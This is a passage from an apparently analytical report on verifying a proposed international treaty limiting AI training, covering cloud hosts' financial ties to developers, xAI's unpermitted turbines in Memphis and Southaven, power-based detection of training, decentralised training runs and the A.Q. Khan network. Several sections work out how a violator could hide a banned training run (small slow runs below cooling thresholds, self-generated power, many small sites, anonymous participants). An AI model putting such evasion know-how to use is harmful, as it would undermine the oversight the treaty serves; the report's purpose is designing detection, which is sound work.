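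As far as the public record shows, the proposal has not become law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as proposed and not enacted, but the entry is based on a copy of the text from March 2025. The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal since then. The National Law Review traces the proposal to two executive orders, one from President Trump in January 2021 and one on AI from President Biden in October 2023. Trump weakened its legal basis by revoking Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

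Even a final version would not have covered Abilene, because it was aimed at foreign customers and OpenAI is American. The remote-access rule of November 2026 doesn't cover Abilene either, because it applies only to data centres abroad. A treaty would need a duty that covered domestic customers, and its members would have to apply that duty to their own leading companies.

### Hosts that need their customers

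Oracle and OpenAI are separate companies, so they would count as two independent parties. But a host that could lose a lot of money if its customer gets into trouble may behave almost like part of the customer.

By March 2026, Oracle reportedly had more than $100 billion in debt to fund its share of Stargate. In September it had $664 billion of contracted future revenue but was still spending more cash than it brought in, according to CNA's *Oracle rises as AI-fueled backlog growth deflects spending worries*. Much of its newly contracted business relies on customers paying in advance or supplying their own chips. A host may have less right to monitor chips that its customer owns.

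OpenAI owns very little. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had no debt and only $46 million of capital spending in a quarter. If a treaty violation ruined OpenAI, much of the loss would fall on the companies that had borrowed to build for it.

Other hosts own part of the developer they serve. Microsoft holds roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). Microsoft also received about 81 per cent of OpenAI's spending on cost of revenue (the direct cost of providing its services), according to accounts that Cape Fear Advisors analysed in the finance newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

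Anthropic has similar ties, which its October 2026 prospectus describes in detail. The figures below come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

| Host | Invested in Anthropic | Further investment promised, with conditions | Minimum that Anthropic must spend with the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion | Up to $15 billion | $110 billion through 2036 |
| Google | About $23 billion | $20 billion | $114.5 billion through 2033 |
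| Microsoft | Not among the largest backers | Not given | $44.9 billion |

The prospectus warns investors that relying on a few such companies "creates complex dynamics that could give rise to conflicts of interest". The warning is about commercial conflicts, but the same ties would affect a host's willingness to report a violation. Fortune (2026) cites estimates that Amazon owns a mid-to-high-teens percentage of Anthropic. Reports before the planned listing valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion or more. At $1.5 trillion, a 15 per cent stake is worth $225 billion. If news of a violation cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, the holder would lose $22.5 billion, about a thousand times the $20 million reward in the earlier example.

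An owner would suffer this loss however the news came out, so if it expected inspectors to discover the violation soon, it would lose little more by reporting first. It also has a strong reason to stop the developer from starting the violation. Ownership therefore probably makes a host more useful for preventing violations and less useful for exposing them.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build or sell models that compete with Anthropic's. Unlike most suppliers in a secret AI project, they would therefore gain something by reporting their customer. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, is the clearest example of a competitor acting as host. Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month to rent the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, according to Your AI Reference (2026), a website relaying CNBC's account of SpaceX's prospectus. Either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice. A host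 in that position would lose $15 billion a year in rent by reporting its customer, but it could damage a competitor and take back the chips for its own models.

It might also find another tenant quickly, at least in the 2026 market. OpenAI dropped its plan to expand at Abilene in early March, and Crusoe announced Microsoft as the new customer for the adjoining site on 27 March. Those buildings didn't yet exist, so finding a customer for them was easier than replacing one in a working data centre. And a treaty that stopped most frontier training could leave many hosts with idle chips, which would make each remaining customer harder to replace.

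No formula converts these ties into an exact number of parties. In the earlier three-year example, two independent parties each had a 2 per cent chance of confessing per year, which gave an 11 per cent chance that at least one would confess over the three years. If dependence on the developer cuts the host's yearly chance to 0.5 per cent, the combined chance falls to 7 per cent, not much above the 6 per cent for a developer acting alone.

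### Developers that own their clouds

Abilene involves more separate companies than some of OpenAI's newer sites. In Milam County, Texas, SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is building the data centre, will operate it, and plans to supply most of its power. SoftBank will also own the hardware, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). One corporate group thus does the work that Oracle, Crusoe and several others share at Abilene. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a far larger site, a 10-gigawatt campus, from the same subsidiary (Deutscher, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, 2026).

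Google doesn't need an outside host. It designs its own AI chips and trains its models in its own cloud. If it secretly trained a banned model, its cloud division would have the same kind of records as Oracle, but would answer to the same management as the researchers. Other companies help make the chips and power the buildings, but they would know no more than their counterparts at Abilene. Employees could still blow the whistle, but for leniency there would effectively be only one party.

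This arrangement is common among the largest sites. Of the four biggest known AI data centres in a ranking by Epoch AI, one is Abilene and another is owned by Amazon for Anthropic. SpaceX's AI business and Meta each own one of the other two.

Developers that rent could also do without a host if the violation were small enough. OpenAI's capital spending in one quarter was $46 million, which would buy about 1,500 H100-equivalents at the MIRI draft's prices. A developer with that many chips in its own building could finish the smallest banned training run in about eight days, and no cloud company would have a record of it.

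## Electricity for a hidden cluster: xAI's power plants in Memphis and Southaven

A developer that owns its chips and its building still needs electricity. A large cluster normally gets it from a utility, which knows where the load is and how big it is. A developer could try to avoid involving a utility by generating its own power. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot and now belongs to SpaceX, has generated its own power on a large scale for its Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. Its case shows which outsiders a developer still depends on when it does this, and how much they notice. The case can't show whether power suppliers would keep a secret, because xAI ran its gas turbines openly and its opponents accuse it of polluting the air, not of hiding computers.

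### How much power a violation needs

An H100 draws 700 watts, but the rest of its server also needs power. Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023) gives the power capacity of Nvidia's eight-chip server as 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. On that basis, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, not including cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) usually assumes that a whole site needs 1.2 to 1.4 times as much power as its computers.

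By the same ranking, the computers at Colossus 2, xAI's second site, could draw about 946 megawatts in November 2026. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. About a fifth of Epoch AI's estimates are probably wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, so the true figure for Colossus 2 could well be 700 or 1,300 megawatts.

The electricity needed for a training run depends a good deal on the type of chip. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), which is about 2,100 watts each. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. That implies Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, at roughly 800 watts each, so the same training run would use about two and a half times as much electricity on Huawei's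 chips. Chips also become more efficient over time. Scher and Thiergart cite performance per watt improving about 1.6 times a year, which would cut the power needed for a given amount of computing by three-quarters in three years.

The energy a run consumes doesn't depend on how many chips share the work. If the run takes C operations, and each chip does r operations a second and draws w watts, the energy is C × w / r. For the smallest run the MIRI draft would ban, 10²⁴ operations on H100s, this comes to about 350 megawatt-hours, less than 40 American homes use in a year. Outsiders might notice the power, meaning how fast the site uses that energy, but a developer can keep it low by taking longer over the run.

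| Size of run | H100s | Duration | Power, before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 100 | 117 days | 0.13 MW |
| 10²⁴ operations | 1,000 | 12 days | 1.3 MW |
| 10²⁶ operations | 1,000 | 3.2 years | 1.3 MW |
| 10²⁶ operations | 10,000 | 117 days | 13 MW |
| 10²⁶ operations | 100,000 | 12 days | 130 MW |

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a data centre above about 10 megawatts needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. The paper cites a program for classifying satellite images that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. A 1-megawatt data centre uses the same kind of cooling units as hospitals and hotels. A 100-kilowatt cluster fits in a 12-metre container, and millions of commercial customers in the United States have similar loads.

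The first three runs in the table would therefore need no conspicuous supply of electricity, even though one of them is a hundred times the draft's limit. The fourth would need slightly more than the 10-megawatt threshold on H100s, but only 8 megawatts at Colossus 2's efficiency. A developer would have to worry about who supplies its power only if it wanted to finish sooner or train a much larger model.

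### Turbines on trailers

xAI started running gas turbines at Colossus 1, its first Memphis site, in 2024. It had no permit and relied on an exemption that lasted 364 days, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. It then applied for a permit for 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a group of environmental lawyers, counted as many as 35.

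In April 2025 the lawyers published thermal images as part of their evidence. These images record heat, so they can show which turbines are running as well as how many there are. Floodlight's *A different set of rules* reports that they revealed more than 30 turbines without permits. County officials maintained that the turbines didn't need permits, although the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had long held that such turbines did. xAI promised equipment to reduce emissions and pointed to its investment in the city. In July the county issued a permit for 15 turbines, and xAI removed the other 20, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

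For Colossus 2, xAI put its power plant about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told the company that it would treat the turbines as "mobile" and "temporary" because they would stay on flatbed trailers, so they could run for up to a year without an air permit. Installation began on 1 August, according to a notice of intent to sue from the environmental law group Earthjustice. By the following spring the site had at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts.

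The EPA said again in January 2026 that such turbines need a permit before they can run. Nearly two weeks later, Floodlight's journalists flew a drone with a thermal camera over the plant and filmed turbines running (*We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules*, 2026). The state issued a permit in March, but it was for 41 permanent turbines that xAI was still building (TecnoAndroid, *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*, 2026).

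Opponents had trouble keeping count of the temporary gas generators. In May they learned that the number had risen to 33, and the regulator then confirmed that it was actually 46, according to Canary Media's *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers*. By October the number was 69.

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens sue polluters. In June the Justice Department asked the judge, Debra Brown, to dismiss the case, arguing that the data centre was "a matter of paramount national security". Brown refused on 19 October. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) quotes her reasoning that Congress meant to let citizens sue even when governments decline to enforce the law.

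On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's own request for dismissal and held that the turbines were not mobile sources (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, 2026). She has not decided whether xAI broke the law, and in early November the NAACP was still waiting for a ruling on its request to stop the turbines while the case continues. On 30 November the government asked permission to appeal the first decision (Setty, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, 2026). The state regulator says the ruling doesn't bind it because it isn't a party to the case. xAI plans to remove the temporary turbines by July 2027.

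xAI's opponents exposed the turbines within months, but the company was still using them more than a year after installing the first. A small banned run can be over in twelve days, so a treaty that relied on neighbours and courts would need a much faster way to act on reports.

### Who is still involved without the grid

A knowing party is a conspirator in the violation, while a witness has seen something useful but done nothing wrong. Leniency can work only on conspirators, because witnesses have no penalty to escape. To get witnesses to talk, a treaty would have to offer them protection, a reward or simply somewhere to report, or make reporting a legal duty.

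The public record names few of xAI's suppliers, so this table infers what each would know from its role.

| Outsider | What it would probably know | Conspirator or witness under a treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine seller or lessor | How much capacity it delivered, where and when | Conspirator if it knew what the power was for, otherwise a witness |
| Gas pipeline company | How much fuel the plant burns | The same |
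| Grid utility | Any connection or backup supply the developer asks for | The same |
| Permit office | The equipment the developer declares | Witness, unless officials knowingly help to hide the site |
| Construction crews | The layout, and perhaps the racks and cooling | Mostly witnesses |
| Neighbours | Noise, fumes and traffic | Witnesses |

Generating its own power increased the number of outside organisations xAI needed. It added a turbine supplier and a gas supplier, and xAI still relied partly on the grid utility in Memphis, where it was paying $35 million for a substation to support the local grid. A gas meter also reveals nearly as much as an electricity meter. If the turbines turn 35 per cent of the fuel's energy into electricity, a typical efficiency for small ones, a plant producing 495 megawatts burns gas at a rate of about 1,400 megawatts, which the pipeline company would be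 very unlikely to miss.

But these suppliers would have little reason to suspect a banned training run. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the developers of the largest proposed AI campuses intend to build and run their own off-grid power, so turbine makers have many such customers. ProEnergy, a Missouri company that rebuilds old aircraft engines as generators, supplied eight for xAI's operation in Mississippi and has an order for 13 more from Crusoe, the builder of the Abilene site, according to the Vietnamese report *Cái khó ló cái khôn* (Soha, 2026). A supplier could therefore learn almost nothing from a turbine order about whether its customer was breaking a treaty, and a secret cluster may involve more organisations without any of the added ones knowingly colluding.

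A developer with enough money can also replace some suppliers. SpaceX has started making turbine blades itself to speed up production, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). Doing without a gas pipeline would be much harder.

In Memphis and Southaven, witnesses raised the alarm. Residents complained about constant noise from the power plants, and some have proposed a class action over it. xAI and SpaceX call several of the claims legally flawed (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*). The residents didn't need to know anything about AI to complain, and xAI could not have bought a whole suburb's silence as easily as one supplier's.

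The permit office was a less reliable source of evidence. It treated the turbines as mobile, so it didn't get the records that a permit would have produced, and Canary Media notes that the state had no way to measure the plant's toxic emissions. The office was also slow to notice construction. xAI's subsidiary cleared or built on about 30 acres before getting the water-pollution permits it needed. State officials realised this at a meeting with the company in July 2026 and confirmed it by inspecting the next day, but work at one of the sites appeared to have started around the beginning of the year, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*.

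Neighbours would also notice much less at a smaller site, and a violator would need only one turbine of the average size in the NAACP's complaint, rather than 69. Such a turbine produces about 18 megawatts, enough to power 14,000 H100s, not counting cooling. Those chips could finish the smallest banned run in under a day and one a hundred times larger in less than three months.

### Private and state-owned utilities

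A utility has to know about a large new load well before it delivers any power. It first studies whether its lines and transformers can handle the load, and for this interconnection study it needs the site, the maximum load and the start date. Soha cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a new 100-megawatt connection in northern Virginia takes about seven years. Inspectors who saw connection requests could learn of a big cluster long before anyone trained a model on it.

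The customer may ask for confidentiality or apply through a subsidiary, and the utility doesn't need to know what the computers will do. It becomes a knowing party only if it learns more than the study requires, for example if the customer asks it to record a data centre as a factory.

Whether leniency would then work depends on the size of the load. Suppose a utility sells 130 megawatts all year round at $60 per megawatt-hour and keeps a tenth of the price as profit, or about $6.8 million a year. With the $10 million fine and 5 per cent yearly risk of discovery used earlier, silence is worth about $43 million to it, more than a $20 million reward. The fine would have to exceed $136 million, or two years of sales to that customer, before silence became unprofitable, so leniency works for a load this large only if fines grow with the contract. For a cluster of 1,000 chips, the utility would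 earn about $70,000 a year against an expected fine of $500,000 a year, so a sensible utility would never knowingly take part and leniency would add little.

A private utility has some reasons to be candid. Regulators control its licence and often its prices, and it has thousands of other customers, so losing one developer would not ruin it.

Whether a state-owned utility is independent enough to report a violation depends on who is behind it. Memphis Light, Gas and Water is owned by the city and buys its power from the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority. If a private developer in Memphis broke a treaty against Washington's wishes, both utilities would be independent of the developer, and their public owners might be glad to report it. If the federal government wanted the violation, the Tennessee Valley Authority would count as part of the principal. The city utility would still be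 separate on paper, but it could hardly defy its only large supplier. If a government that wanted a violation controlled every utility, there would be no independent power supplier to report it.

The Justice Department's part in the NAACP case suggests how a government might behave if it needed the model. The department argued that the Pentagon relies on a version of Grok for military operations, including in Iran (Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*). Mississippi's regulator also sided with xAI on the permits. The case went ahead because the law gave private citizens their own right to sue, and a treaty could similarly let residents complain directly to international inspectors.

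### Confessions or meter readings

The best argument for offering leniency to electricity suppliers who report themselves is that inspectors can't tell a data centre from an innocent load by its meter readings. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 137 American cryptocurrency mines alone have a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A utility manager who had agreed to disguise a customer could tell inspectors which load to visit, but leniency works only if someone at the utility knew that the customer was running a data centre.

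Physical measurements work whether or not the supplier is guilty. At declared sites, inspectors can compare the actual power draw with what the declared chips should need, which Scher and Thiergart call power accounting. A site with 10,000 declared H100s should draw about 13 megawatts before cooling, and another 1,000 hidden among them would add 1.3 megawatts. Inspectors would need a meter for this, because Epoch AI's estimates from outside the site are much too rough. Even with a meter, a mixture of old and new chips would make the comparison difficult.

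Power measurements might also reveal whether the chips are training AI. During training, chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls together about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes looking for this rhythm. The fluctuations of N chips working in step grow in proportion to N, while unrelated fluctuations grow only with √N, so with 10,000 chips the rhythm is 100 times stronger relative to the background than with one chip. Batteries that smooth the load could hide the rhythm from the main meter, but a meter on the batteries would detect it. The evidence so far comes from synthetic data, and the method needs equipment that takes several readings a second, so ordinary electricity bills would not be enough.

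Electricity is therefore more useful as a physical sign of a hidden cluster than as a source of confessions. A treaty could require utilities, gas suppliers and turbine sellers to report every large load or sale, and penalise those that lie. Leniency would then matter only for the few that had falsified a report. The reporting threshold would have to fall as chips became more efficient. If chips become 1.6 times as efficient each year, a 10-megawatt threshold that covers clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents today would miss clusters of 40,000 in three years.

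Neither approach helps much if the state itself is the violator. It could falsify its own utility's meter readings, prevent the utility from confessing, or bypass the grid altogether. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some American aircraft carriers can produce up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s, and their crews already work for the government. Other states could still use satellites without anyone's permission, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that active concealment could hide even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents from them.

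## Training spread over many owners' computers

A violator might avoid needing a large cluster by dividing the training among many small sites that communicate over the internet. If each site had a different owner, the violation would involve dozens or hundreds of independent parties, far more than the Super Micro scheme did. It might involve only one party if a single developer owned every site.

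### Many sites or many owners

Chips normally exchange results after every training step, which requires links about a thousand times faster than the internet connections between distant sites. Newer methods let each site train alone for many minutes before the sites combine results, so slower connections are enough.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) sorts training runs by how many parties contribute chips and how many locations house them. In centralised training, one party trains a model in one place, as xAI did with Grok 3. In distributed training, one party directs training across several data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many owners contribute chips in many places. The paper treats the remaining combination, several parties bringing chips to one location, as hypothetical.

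Writers often use "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably. For example, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses "decentralized" for a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, which a single large company might undertake. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes "organizational" from "community-driven" decentralisation. Leniency depends on the number of owners, so a company with a dozen sites still counts as one party.

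Kryś and colleagues' strict definition of decentralised training also requires that there be no central coordinator. They wrote in 2025 that no project had fully achieved this. Under a treaty, whoever organised a banned run would be its principal.

### Three decentralised runs

A model's size is the number of its parameters, the values that training adjusts. Its training data consists of tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common rule of thumb, used in the table, is that training takes six operations per parameter per token.

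| Run | Parameters | Computation (FLOP) | Participants | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 30 contributors, with up to 14 eight-chip servers running at once | Those the organisers approved |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 accounts, up to 20 contributing at once | Anyone with the hardware |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines | Anyone, through a gatekeeper |

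*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 42-day training run organised by the start-up Prime Intellect, which used up to 112 H100s across three continents. A public dashboard showed the run's progress.

Covenant-72B was much larger. Its organiser, Covenant AI, used a blockchain (a shared public ledger) to coordinate participants and reward useful contributions (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. A B200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100, so each participant's machines alone would have exceeded the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents and required registration.

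Lidin and colleagues call 70 a lower bound on the number of independent parties behind Covenant-72B, because accounts can change hands. But they counted accounts, and one owner can hold several, so the true number could be lower.

People can also take part in training with much cheaper equipment. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the machines used to train Pluralis-8B had consumer graphics cards. The run took 40 days and was 63 per cent as efficient as training on H100s in one place.

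These models are well behind the frontier. In *ImportAI 449*, an AI research newsletter, Clark writes that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but seems a bit old-fashioned in 2026. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest decentralised models had used about a thousandth of the computation used for xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI thought their developers were unlikely to gather enough computing power to train a frontier model this decade.

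It isn't clear that this growth has continued. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a company blog post, Covenant AI left the network during a governance crisis, and the remaining members planned a model 14 times larger, named Teutonic. The Teutonic models that have appeared since are smaller than that. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* came from an open competition to improve a 10-billion-parameter model. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, a third-party copy of a model description, describes a 110-billion-parameter model that has not yet been trained. 0G Labs (2026) claims in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, using technology it developed with China Mobile. The press release is weak evidence, and a model's size doesn't show how many owners took part.

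A strict treaty would cover even these runs. The MIRI draft requires inspectors' approval for runs above 10²² FLOP, which all three exceeded, and Covenant-72B reached nearly half of the draft's main limit.

### A new definition of a cluster

In the MIRI study *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds that distributed training could cross the thresholds researchers have proposed, though it would cost more than training in one large cluster. The draft treaty already covered small sites that worked together over a network. But if inspectors found one such site, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

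MIRI has therefore changed the draft, as its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains. The registration limit of 16 H100s used to apply only to computing capacity. It now also applies to their total memory of 1,280 gigabytes, since memory limits the size of the model a site can hold. To train an equally good model without registering, a violator would now need about five times as many sites. MIRI first said this would nearly double the cost, while Rahman later put the increase at about 50 per cent.

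The study also rates other countermeasures. These ratings are judgements, since no government has tried the measures against a network of this kind.

| Measure | Against private violators | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
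| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

A chip register is useful because training over many sites is inefficient and so needs more chips in total. But today's chips lack features for checking their location, and these can't be added to most of them later. Until owners replace those chips, inspectors would have to rely on records of who bought them.

Rahman also recommends examining company accounts. By his estimate, secretly training a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $441 million, which a private company in a market economy would find hard to conceal. The MIRI draft also bans far smaller training runs. The smallest of these would cost much less and need far fewer sites, so accountants would be less likely to notice them.

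*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests lowering the permitted size of unregistered clusters or giving the search to intelligence agencies if the memory limit proves insufficient. A lower limit would subject more lawful owners to inspection.

### Whether the technicians would talk

MIRI expects a large secret network to have tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one to set it up and maintain it. It argues that a violator could not guarantee that every technician would keep quiet. That is true, but it doesn't show that a report is likely. The later study also describes a smaller operation, with hundreds or thousands of sites.

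The number of people who know what the network is for depends on how many sites each technician serves. Suppose a network has 10,000 sites and every technician knows its purpose. If each site has its own technician, the chance of exposure within three years is about 11 per cent at the lower of the two leak rates from Grimes's study of conspiracies, and over 90 per cent at the higher rate. If 100 technicians serve all the sites, the chances fall to about 0.1 and 7 per cent.

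These figures also assume that every technician understands what is happening, but many people in a large workforce may know very little. The draft allows sixteen H100s without registration, and they use only about 20 kilowatts before cooling, so a technician who installs them at one site sees nothing wrong. A technician who does this at a hundred sites for the same customer has good reason to ask questions. A treaty could require anyone who installs AI chips at several sites for one customer to report the total, which would give the better-informed technicians something specific to disclose.

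Technicians employed by the developer would be insiders, so reaching them would take a whistleblower programme. An outside maintenance company would be an independent party, and its list of addresses would make it one of the best witnesses to the operation. When a state runs the network, the technicians may be state employees with nowhere safe to report, which is one reason to expect little from whistleblowers there.

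### What a volunteer or a small data centre would recognise

If many owners lend their machines, what each owner knows depends on how the organiser divides the work. Participants in Covenant-72B each trained a full copy of the model, so they could see its size. Anyone who also knew the amount of training data could estimate the total computation with the rule of thumb above.

Participants in Pluralis-8B had less information about the model they were training. The software divided the model into seven stages and gave each contributed machine only one, so no participant held the whole model. Avraham and colleagues chose this design partly to keep the value of the finished model within the network. In a secret run organised the same way, volunteers would have to trust the organiser about the model's size and might not realise that the run broke the treaty.

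These owners would learn little from their own machines. At the speed assumed earlier, eight H100s would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so an owner watching only those chips would never see the network pass the main limit. The approval threshold of 10²² operations is more helpful, because sixteen H100s reach it in about a week. If a small data centre saw a customer train one new model on sixteen H100s for longer than that, it would know that the work needed approval, whatever was happening at other sites. It would still have to establish that the customer was training a model and not just running one.

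A volunteer with one graphics card couldn't make even that check. The average machine in the Pluralis-8B run performed less than a hundredth of 10²² operations. A treaty would probably not punish such a volunteer for an honest mistake, so he would gain nothing from immunity. A simple way to report suspicions, perhaps with a reward, would be more useful.

### What one defector could expose

Suppose the 330 machines that trained Pluralis-8B had belonged to 330 independent owners who all knew they were breaking a treaty. If each owner had the 2 per cent yearly chance of confessing from earlier examples, the chance of at least one confession during the 40-day run would be about 52 per cent. With five owners, it would be about 1 per cent.

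But a confession from one owner might not stop a training run. Machines joined the Pluralis network 669 times and left 607 times, and training continued. INTELLECT-1 was less robust, and its organisers went back to a saved copy after losing four of 12 servers at once. To be useful, a defector would have to lead inspectors to the organiser or to many other participants.

In Covenant-72B, an ordinary participant could have done some of this. Participants uploaded their results to storage accounts whose locations everyone on the network could see, so a defector could have given inspectors a list of the accounts. The list would not necessarily have included names, but inspectors could have asked Cloudflare, the American company that hosted all the accounts, who held them. INTELLECT-1's organisers thanked many contributors only by their online handles, and may not have known who all of them were.

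The organiser of Pluralis-8B could have exposed much more than any volunteer, because every machine had to pass through a central gatekeeper and a monitoring service recorded how each was performing. A volunteer could have identified the project and perhaps some of the machines that exchanged data with his own.

Rahman argues that inspecting a single site can produce evidence that exposes the rest of the network. This is plausible if the site's records identify the organiser or other sites. Because a network can survive the loss of some sites, he recommends that inspectors visit suspected sites in a coordinated operation rather than one at a time.

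Anonymity also weakens the race to confess. A participant whose partners know him only by an account number has less reason to fear that they will name him. He has more to fear from the organiser, but a treaty that copied American antitrust policy would deny the organiser immunity. For a network of strangers, that exclusion could be a serious mistake, because the organiser may be the only party able to identify everyone. A treaty could instead offer organisers a reduced penalty if they handed over the model and a complete list of participants.

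### Open networks and closed ones

Anyone with eight B200 GPUs, including a government inspector, could have joined the Covenant-72B training run. The organiser, Covenant AI, also published progress reports, such as *Checkpoint-One*, which announced an early version of the model. Inspectors could therefore learn about a run like this without anyone self-reporting. Stopping it might be harder because, as Kryś and colleagues warn, a network with no central control would have no obvious off switch.

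A closed network is easier to keep secret, but its organisers have to find participants without advertising. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. Epoch AI uses it and Bitcoin to estimate how large decentralised training could become. Both recruited strangers in public. A secret project that recruited this way would risk letting in an inspector. One that accepted only trusted partners would probably stay small or have to buy most of its own machines.

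Trusted partners are also less likely to confess. If the organiser is a state and the participants are its universities and state-owned companies, they may all act as a single party. The same is true of a developer that owns 10,000 sites. Three hundred volunteers who believe they are training a small, legal model are independent of the organiser, but they can't confess to a violation they don't know about.

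Leniency would work best against a closed network of separate companies that each lent a sizeable cluster and knew how large the model was. Each company would have something to lose if inspectors found the network, and could tell them what the network was training. If 12 such companies each had an independent 2 per cent chance of confessing in a given year, the chance of at least one confession that year would be about 22 per cent. However, if the companies knew one another only by account number, a confession might expose only the company that made it.

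## The A.Q. Khan network: a secret supply chain that several parties could have exposed

The main suppliers to Libya's secret nuclear weapons programme knew one another, unlike the volunteers in an open training network. Several had worked for years with Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's effort to enrich uranium for its bomb. Libya belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and was secretly breaking it with the help of private businesses abroad. Libya's case is therefore a closer analogy to a covert violation of an AI treaty than chip smuggling, which breaks one country's export rules.

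A uranium bomb needs enriched uranium, which contains more than the natural share of the isotope that splits easily. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, and a weapons programme needs thousands of them.

### What the suppliers provided and knew

After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Pakistan bought much of its own nuclear equipment discreetly in Europe. Khan kept the contacts he made this way and later sold to other countries. Many of the public details come from B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who arranged orders, payments and shipping. The Royal Malaysia Police published his account in *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004). Tahir was a suspect, so he may have understated his own part.

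The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), compared Libya's account with shipping documents, payments and interviews. It reported its findings in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). A third source, Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, covers the Swiss trial of the engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco. Albright and Rietz attended the hearing for an American research institute that had helped the prosecutors.

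| Participant | What it supplied | What it knew | What it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan, Pakistan | Centrifuge designs and complete centrifuges | Everything | Unknown |
| Tahir, Dubai | Orders, payments and shipping | Where the goods were going | Unknown |
| Tinner family, Switzerland | Valves and other parts, machine tools, and Urs's work at the Malaysian factory | By their own plea, that they were helping Libya towards a bomb | 22.5 million Swiss francs from Tahir |
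| Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, and partners in South Africa | Systems that feed uranium gas into centrifuges and draw it off | Enough for courts to convict them | Unknown |
| Turkish suppliers | Castings, electrical cabinets and voltage regulators, by Tahir's account | Unproven | Unknown |
| SCOPE, Malaysia | 14 types of aluminium part | According to the police, that the parts were for the oil and gas industry | About 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million) |
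| Bikar Metal, Singapore | 300 tonnes of aluminium | Unclear, and the metal was not a controlled item | Unknown |

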